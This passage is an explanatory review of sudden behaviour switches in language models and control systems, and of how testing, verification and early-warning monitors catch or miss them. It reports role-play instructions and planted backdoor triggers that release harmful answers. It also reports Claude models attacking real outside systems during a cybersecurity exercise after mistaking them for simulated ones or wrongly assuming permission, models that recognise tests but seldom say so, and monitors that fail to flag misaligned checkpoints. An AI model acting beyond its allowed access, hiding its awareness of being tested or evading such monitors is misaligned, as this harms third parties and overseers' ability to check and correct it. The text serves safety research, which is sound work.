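The accumulating evidence can come from the model itself. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, derive a formula for when an answer that starts well turns bad. They study one simplified attention head, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens. It works as follows:

1. Vectors represent the prompt (A), good content (B) and bad content (D).
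2. The head averages the vectors of the text so far. The weight of each is e raised to its dot product with the latest one. (The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way.)
3. The program writes the content whose vector has the largest dot product with this average, and repeats.

Suppose the prompt favors B. After n pieces of B, the average favors D if n is greater than

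(A·B − A·D)·e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B)]

In Johnson and Huo's example, this comes to 2.6, so the program writes B three times and then switches to D. Each B dilutes the influence of the prompt. A text made only of B favors D, because D is a longer vector than B and points in nearly the same direction. If all the vectors had the same length, B·D could never exceed B·B, and this delayed switch could not happen.

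The predicted time of the switch is very sensitive to the vectors. In the same example, D is (0.866, 0.5, 0). Reducing its first number by 3%, to 0.84, postpones the switch from three pieces of B to seven. Reducing it by 5%, to 0.82, prevents the switch. Predicting the exact moment in a real model therefore requires very accurate estimates of the model's vectors for B and D.

The formula is exact for this idealized head. The main example from a complete model is GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which switched from repeating one phrase to repeating another. This shows that such switches occur, but one example is little evidence about whether the formula can predict when they happen.

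In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested seven complete models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They estimated B and D from six phrases each, such as statements that the Earth is round or flat. For three loaded questions, they predicted whether each model would produce undesirable content immediately or only after some acceptable content, and were right in 19 of 21 cases.

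They compare this with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A fairer baseline is to always guess the more common outcome. If 17 of the 21 cases went the same way, that guess would be right 17 times. The 21 cases come from only three questions and three families of models, so they are not independent. The test concerns the order of events, not the step at which a switch occurs.

The evidence from commercial chatbots is weaker still. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) applies the approach to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which ChatGPT-4o gave harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses to high-risk prompts. The rate varied by subject, and repeated prompts gave mixed results. Both findings are compatible with the formula, but also with almost any other theory. Outsiders also can't calculate the formula's prediction for ChatGPT-4o, because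 they can't inspect the model's internal vectors.

Data from real conversations support the more general idea that earlier text makes similar text more likely later. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had been harmed by conversations with chatbots. The share of undesirable content so far was the strongest predictor of whether the next reply would be undesirable, while the length of the conversation made almost no difference. But a user who keeps pressing the same delusion could produce this pattern even if the chatbot's earlier replies had no effect.

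### Triggers

A trigger can change a model's behavior in one step as much as several examples do gradually. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Three open models gave harmful responses to between 65% and 89% of them, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% without the instruction. The instruction therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful response by at least 40 and at most about 1,500, depending on the model. If each example tripled the odds, it would take three to seven examples to produce the same effect.

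An instruction like this is easy to spot, but other triggers have no obvious connection to the behavior they release. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a trigger that someone plants during training. It may be a phrase that means nothing to anyone else. If the phrase appears in one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Drift of character

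Behavior can also change over a conversation without the model being told to play a role. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They call the direction from the average of these roles to the model's normal activations the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how far it is from its usual character.

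They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model as the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

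Distance from the model's usual assistant character predicts harmful answers only moderately. In an experiment that assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second, the correlation between this distance and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as the demon.

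The model's position seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than moving a little further from its starting point each time, as the word "drift" implies. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In another conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a dealer in inside information and at first gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to normal, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

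So the position seems to carry over little from earlier in the conversation. This isn't certain, because messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the latest one also contains some information about those before it. Sending the same final message after many different histories would be a cleaner test.

Lu and colleagues also kept the models in character by raising the activations, at several layers of the network, whenever they fell below a set position on the axis. This reduced harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A low position on the axis is therefore at least partly a cause of the harmful responses.

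### Sampled words

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Most tokens affect only the wording, but some decide the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in answers from GPT-3.5. At every token of an answer, they substituted the likely alternatives, had the model finish the text 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for points where the distribution of final answers changed suddenly.

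| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |
| Writing a short story with a set choice of endings | 7% |
| School math problems | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

These percentages are rough because each task had only about 30 questions. A result of 30% is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 48%.

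In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer was the most likely one until the model named the wrong actress in its first step of reasoning. After that, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong actress. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so high final confidence may only mean that the earlier text has already settled the answer. Some switches happened at tokens that seem to carry no meaning. In a math problem, writing an opening bracket instead of "by" changed the most likely answer.

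GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones often check their reasoning and can recover from a bad step, but chance still affects what current agents do. In 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic stopped attacking an outside system when it recognized the name of a real company. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the moment and let the model take up to 10 more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. If each block of 10 actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but if the chances are not independent, it might never stop.

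### Real systems mistaken for part of an exercise

That attack was one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model gained access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models misjudged the situation in different ways:

| Model | How it described the systems | What stopped it in edited reruns |
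|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | An explicit statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | No reruns |

Belief in a simulation fits only two of the incidents. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but was mistaken about whether it had permission to act against it. Stronger evidence that the company was real lowered its rate of acting against the target only slightly, from 69% to 67%, while a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%.

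The internal research model's conclusion about whether its situation was real seems to have controlled its behavior. The model backed off every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they inserted a statement that it was simulated.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to judge every item, while the original didn't have to address the question and had also read instructions saying it had no internet access. An agent that is already sure it is in a perfect simulation will also expect the simulation to look real, so realistic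 details can't change its conclusion.

But the changes in its answers over time are hard to justify by the evidence. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility about 88% of the time. The rate fell to about 15% over the next 200 actions and later to almost zero, although the model kept seeing signs that the internet was real. The rate then jumped back to about 40% when the software shortened the transcript to save space. The weights and the outside world had not changed at that moment, so the shorter context is the likely cause.

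Its stated belief also had less influence on its actions than one might expect. Just before it committed to the plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was real stopped it from going ahead, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

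A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Part of the reason may be that the model's recent output outweighed the earlier reminder, which resembles the tipping that Johnson and Huo describe.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says that it drew too strong a conclusion from what the models wrote. In a later simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described the situation as fake in some way. Because the situation was in fact simulated, these runs can't show what the models would do if they mistook a real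 situation for a fake one.

### Suspecting a test

Models also infer, often correctly, that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports a rise in evaluation awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Such figures are comparable only if researchers measure them the same way, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not mention it otherwise.

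According to Hobbhahn, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behavior more common, and adding it made such behavior rarer. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, by contrast, the harmful runs were ones in which the models called the situation fake. A plausible explanation is that a model has reason to be careful if it thinks it is being graded, but may excuse harmful behavior if it thinks nobody involved is real. Developers therefore need to know how often a model suspects it is being tested and what it concludes from that about how to act.

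### Modes or context sensitivity

A skeptic could object that the term "mode" adds nothing here. A language model's output always depends on its context, so saying that the model switched modes may only restate that a different context produced a different answer. The formula of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues is consistent with this objection, since it is also the formula for ordinary logistic regression, which fits many smooth responses that involve no modes.

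The idea of a mode does make further predictions that experiments can test:

- **Intermediate contexts should give one behavior or the other.** With six cynical examples, separate conversations should be either clearly cynical or clearly ordinary, with few half-cynical ones. Averages over many conversations can't show this.
- **Unrelated behaviors should change together.** If the examples concern only politics, the model's advice about money should turn cynical at about the same point.
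- **One internal change should move the whole set.** Shifting a single direction in the activations should change all these behaviors, and holding it fixed should prevent the change even when the context calls for it.
- **The switch should show hysteresis.** Going back should take more evidence than the simple sum of the examples implies.

The results on the Assistant Axis are the best support so far for the internal prediction, although the models' behavior changed gradually as the researchers shifted them along the axis. The evidence on hysteresis is mixed. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, which counts against a lasting mode. Mythos 5 resisted a reminder after only three turns, which might count in favor of one, but recent text may have outweighed older text.

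A direct test would use examples of both kinds. In the cynic example, ten cynical answers give a probability of 98%. If each ordinary answer divides the odds by three, four of them bring the probability back to 42%, the same as after six cynical answers alone. If a real model needed many more than four, even with the order and recency of the examples controlled, it would have a persistent mode. If four were enough, context sensitivity would explain the result as well as a persistent mode would.

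## What tests, guarantees and warning signals can catch

Developers can try to find a mode switch before it happens in use by testing the agent on many cases, proving that it is safe across a range of cases, or watching for signs that a sudden change is coming. Each approach depends on assumptions that a mode switch can break.

### Random testing and the 3/n rule

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of cases. If the test cases are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

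The same calculation shows how hard it is to find a rare mode. If a mode occurs in one case out of 10,000, then 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and a tester needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. A single encounter is also little evidence of how the agent behaves in that mode. To show that the agent fails in less than 1% of its encounters with the mode, the tester needs 300 encounters without a failure, which takes about 3 million random tests.

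The bound holds only if the tests contain the same mix of cases as real use. Suppose an agent always fails in a mode that makes up one test in 20,000 on average. It still has a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If that mode makes up 1% of cases after deployment, the agent will fail in it 200 times as often as would be expected in testing. A power cut can change the mix this much by making dark traffic lights common.

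The agent also has to stay the same. The count has to restart after retraining, since a single update can change an agent's preferred action in many states. A language model may also behave differently in testing than in use if it detects signs that it is being tested.

### Targeted testing

A tester who knows about the rare mode and can create it at will needs only 300 tests instead of 3 million random ones. If all 300 pass, the failure rate within the mode is below about 1%. Since the mode occurs once in 10,000 cases, it adds less than one failure per million cases overall. Calculating this overall rate requires knowing how common the mode is.

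Knowing that a boundary exists can help testers find failures even if they don't know where it is. In the earlier example of a car that steers smoothly around an obstacle, the car crashed from a strip of starting positions at least 1.8 cm wide. If the starting positions vary over 4 m, random testing needs about 660 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the strip. A tester can find it much faster by taking one start from which the car passes on the left and one from which it passes on the right, testing the midpoint, and repeating this on the half that still has a left pass at one end and a right pass at the other. Eight halvings would shrink 4 m to 1.6 cm, which is too narrow to contain the strip, so one of the first eight midpoints must produce a crash.

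Engineers who don't know where an agent will fail often try extreme conditions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools that check neural network controllers. In one task, a controller has to balance a double pendulum whose two angles and two speeds each start between 1.0 and 1.3. One tool started all four at 1.3 and found a failure within 18 control steps. Using the same method, it found a failure in an airplane controller within seven steps. Another tool, which begins with random runs, also found both failures, so they were not especially rare.

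Testers cannot target a guard that they don't suspect. The halving method worked because the agent behaved differently at the two ends of the range. If it behaves the same at both ends, testers have no sign of a narrow band between them where it does something else. Random tests can still find such a band, but the 3/n rule limits how small a band they can reliably detect.

### Lipschitz certificates

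A passed test can also cover nearby starting states. If the agent passed by a margin m, and the outcome has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the starting state, then every starting state within a distance m/L of the tested one is also safe.

The certificate is invalid if there is a guard within that distance. In the earlier example of the dropped ball, suppose the ball is safe if it is rising at 2 m/s or more 0.4516 seconds after release. A ball dropped from 1 m passes with a margin of 1.5 m/s. For drops between 0.7 m and 1 m, the velocity at that moment changes by less than 5 m/s per metre of drop height, so with L = 5 the certificate would cover all heights within 30 cm of the test. It is correct for the lower heights, but a ball dropped from 1 mm higher than the test is still falling at that moment and is therefore unsafe.

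Closely spaced tests can reveal a jump. Two drops 1 cm apart on opposite sides of the guard differ by about 8 m/s, which implies an L of at least 800, and two drops 1 mm apart imply at least 8,000. If the estimate keeps growing as the tests get closer, the range probably contains a jump, and the developer needs a separate certificate for each side of it.

Certifying the network alone is not enough. Multiplying together the largest stretch factor of each layer gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the controller's output can change with its input. The bound does not limit how fast the physics responds to that output, so a robot with a smooth controller can still experience an abrupt change in force when its foot hits the floor.

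Certificates also take much more computation when the state has many variables. If each test covers a tenth of the range of every variable, covering the full range takes ten tests for one variable and a trillion for 12.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states through time, so it can deal with guards explicitly. For a neural controller in a hybrid system, it works roughly as follows:

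1. Start with a set that contains every allowed initial state, such as a box.
2. Compute a range that contains every output the network could give for states in the set.
3. Use the physics to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next control step.
4. If part of the set reaches a guard, split it off, apply the reset, and follow it under the new mode's rules. Follow the rest under the old rules.
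5. Repeat until the end of the period. If no set ever touches an unsafe state, the system is safe from every allowed start.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact shapes are too complicated to calculate. If a computed set includes an unsafe state, the true set may include it too, or the state may lie only in the extra space. The tool then has to divide the initial set into smaller pieces and try again, or report that the result is inconclusive.

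Splitting at guards can make the number of cases grow exponentially. If every set splits in two at each step, there are 1,024 sets after 10 steps and about a million after 20. A tool can merge sets to save work, but the merged set may include states that none of the original sets contained. For example, a box that contains both a rising ball and a falling one at the floor also contains a motionless ball there. Hybrid zonotopes, which *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies to neural controllers, store many pieces compactly by combining continuous ranges with yes-or-no variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables can describe up to about a million pieces, although a tool may still have to search through many of them.

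The 2026 competition gives a good idea of what these tools can handle. Four tools attempted 12 tasks. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, or took more than 12 inputs, which makes them tiny compared with networks that process camera images or text. The table shows how three of the tools did on some of the harder tasks:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
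|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result listed | Not proved |

CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the result only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, with a trillionth of the volume. In the navigation task, the second controller had learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, which made it much easier to verify.

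The task closest to mode switching involves an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses nine networks. Every second, the previous advice to the pilot determines which network chooses the next advice. Ten steps could produce about 3.5 billion sequences of advice, but CROWN-Reach avoided tracking them all by showing at each step that only one piece of advice was possible. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom code because they do not normally support several controllers.

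The pilot can also respond to most advice with any of three accelerations. The tools modeled only a pilot who always chose the middle one, or always the one that brought the aircraft closer together, rather than every combination of choices. Under the second assumption, the system was safe for one of four initial climb rates and unsafe for the other three. The three failures are conclusive because the system has to be safe whatever the pilot chooses, but the proof of safety covers only pilots who choose as assumed.

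Tools for hybrid systems without neural networks face similar limits. In the competition for nonlinear systems, also titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), only two of the seven tasks had hybrid dynamics. Grazing contact is difficult for these tools too, because part of a set of states may cross the guard while the rest just misses it. Organizers added a task with grazing contact in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020).

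A proof also depends on the model of the system. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its specification when the network updated its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled the output as changing continuously, and the same controller failed under that model. Similarly, if the model omits a guard, the proof does not account for it.

### Minimum dwell time

As Heemels and colleagues warn, a system can be unstable even if each of its modes is stable. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y, and two modes:

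- Mode A: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y
- Mode B: new x = 0.5x, new y = 0.5y + 2x

If the system stays in either mode, both errors eventually shrink to zero. But each mode first lets one error increase the other. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, mode A gives (2, 0.5). Switching to B gives (1, 4.25), and switching back to A gives (9, 2.1).

The table shows the long-run growth of the errors over one full cycle, which is a stay in A and an equally long stay in B.

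| Steps in each mode | Errors multiply per cycle by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

The system is stable if it stays in each mode for at least five steps, even if the stays vary in length. This lower limit is called a minimum dwell time. More generally, suppose that after a time t in any mode, a disturbance is at most C·e^(−λt) times its original size, where C allows for temporary growth and λ is the rate of decay. Any stay longer than ln(C)/λ then shrinks the disturbance. With C = 10 and λ = 1 per second, the minimum is 2.3 seconds.

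If the controller decides when to switch, designers can enforce a dwell time, which is a minimum time between switches. Hysteresis added to prevent dithering also keeps switches apart, because a state that moves at no more than 1 m/s needs at least 0.2 seconds to cross an overlap 0.2 m wide. But a robot can't postpone the moment its foot hits the floor, and a car that must wait before changing modes may brake too late. The dwell-time guarantee also assumes that every mode is stable by itself.

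### Critical slowing down

Some sudden changes give a warning that can be detected without a detailed model. As a system at rest approaches a bifurcation, it often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

Let x be the distance from the resting state, and suppose it follows dx/dt = −λx plus random noise, where λ is the recovery rate. After a time τ, a fraction e^(−λτ) of the original disturbance remains. Noise added in the meantime is independent of the earlier reading, so the correlation between two readings τ apart is also e^(−λτ). With one reading per unit of time, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 as λ falls from 1 to 0.1.

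The fluctuations also grow. Noise of strength σ adds σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2λ times the variance. These balance at a variance of σ²/(2λ), so the variance increases tenfold over the same range. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives both formulas.

In the earlier example dx/dt = μx − x³, the recovery rate near x = 0 is −μ when μ is negative, so it falls to zero at the bifurcation. The same happens in a group of agents that follow the majority. If each agent chooses once per round on average, a small imbalance of opinion decays at a rate of 1 − K per round. At K = 0.9, the correlation between successive rounds is about 0.90. An operator could watch for this correlation to rise as the agents become more strongly coupled.

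A guard crossing gives no such warning, because the recovery rate depends on the current mode's rules, not on the distance to the guard. A car's response to small steering errors on dry asphalt is the same 100 m before a patch of ice as 1 m before it. If engineers know where the guard is, they can measure the distance directly. For example, a foot 5 cm above the floor and descending at 0.5 m/s will land in a tenth of a second.

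### False alarms and missed warnings

Honeybee colonies provide a recent test of these signals outside the laboratory. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had mite infestations and collapsed, while five treated hives survived. The researchers measured how often a collapsing hive showed a stronger warning trend than a surviving one, where guessing would give 50%:

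| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising correlation | 48% | 38% |
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

The simplest signal, a falling temperature, did best. But with only five hives in each group, random guessing would typically score about 19 percentage points above or below 50%, so even 66% could be chance. The results show that the slowing-down signals were not reliable alarms for these hives, but there were too few hives to rank the signals.

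Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony model in which collapse is a bifurcation and slowing down does occur. With a year of data, they found no lasting statistically significant signal. With 10,000 days of data, significant signals appeared after about 1,600 days, which can be too late because infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

The same signals can appear far from any bifurcation. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows this for non-normal systems, in which a disturbance can grow before it dies away. Mode A in the dwell-time example is such a system. Suppose independent noise of equal strength affects x and y at every step, and the coupling from y to x rises from 0 to 2. The variance of x then increases tenfold, and the correlation between its successive values rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Yet the long-run decay rate stays the same, and the system is no closer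 to instability.

The absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety, because real slowing down can also go unnoticed. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that stable parts of a system can mask the growth in variance and correlation. For example, suppose a sensor measures the sum of 11 independent quantities with equal variance, and only one of them slows down. If that quantity's variance increases tenfold, the variance of the sum less than doubles.

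### Warnings during neural network training

Several researchers in 2026 looked for signals that precede grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing examples to generalizing. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) measured how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, which indicates how curved the loss is. This measure rose beforehand in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 that did on a task with nested brackets. The signal rarely missed grokking on these two tasks, but the counts don't measure how often it gives false alarms.

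Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network spreads its internal activity over the available dimensions. In all ten runs, this measure fell below a threshold before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. But it also collapsed in a simpler type of network that never showed delayed generalization, so an alarm based on it would have been false there.

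Howe (2026) tested false alarms more directly in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would form induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The warning signal was the appearance of an earlier component that attends to the previous token. This component appeared a median of 975 steps before the induction heads, or about 15% of the training time, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs formed them. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

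Howe then trained networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. At first the signal gave no false alarms in these blocked runs. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, it gave false alarms in all ten. These disappeared when the method also required a small improvement in the model's copying at the same checkpoint. The corrected method gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

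The warning time depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the 975-step gap 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better than a fixed number of steps, since over 80 runs the signal typically appeared 84% of the way to the new ability. Using a fixed range around that proportion, Howe correctly predicted when the ability would appear in all five runs at a new learning rate.

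This is good evidence that researchers can forecast a sudden change when they know its mechanism. The results are less encouraging for signals that don't require this knowledge. One of Howe's signals of this kind at first seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it produced false alarms in a confirmation test. For most dangerous abilities, nobody yet knows which component to watch.

Methods for warning of misaligned behavior are less developed. Rao and colleagues found that peaks in the gradient do not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Nghiem and colleagues built a more accurate monitor from a model's activations, but its median warning time was zero. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, not from the 12 runs that stayed safe.

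The monitor's alarms would be less reliable if dangerous checkpoints were rare. In the test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1% were, about two in three alarms would be false at the same error rates. A developer could still use the monitor to decide when to run a slower behavioral test.

The monitor also needs recalibration when the training changes. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on small adapters and then used it on training that changed all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger model, Qwen 14B, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it on that model, it missed 16%. If a model was already misaligned when training began, recalibration did not restore reliable detection.
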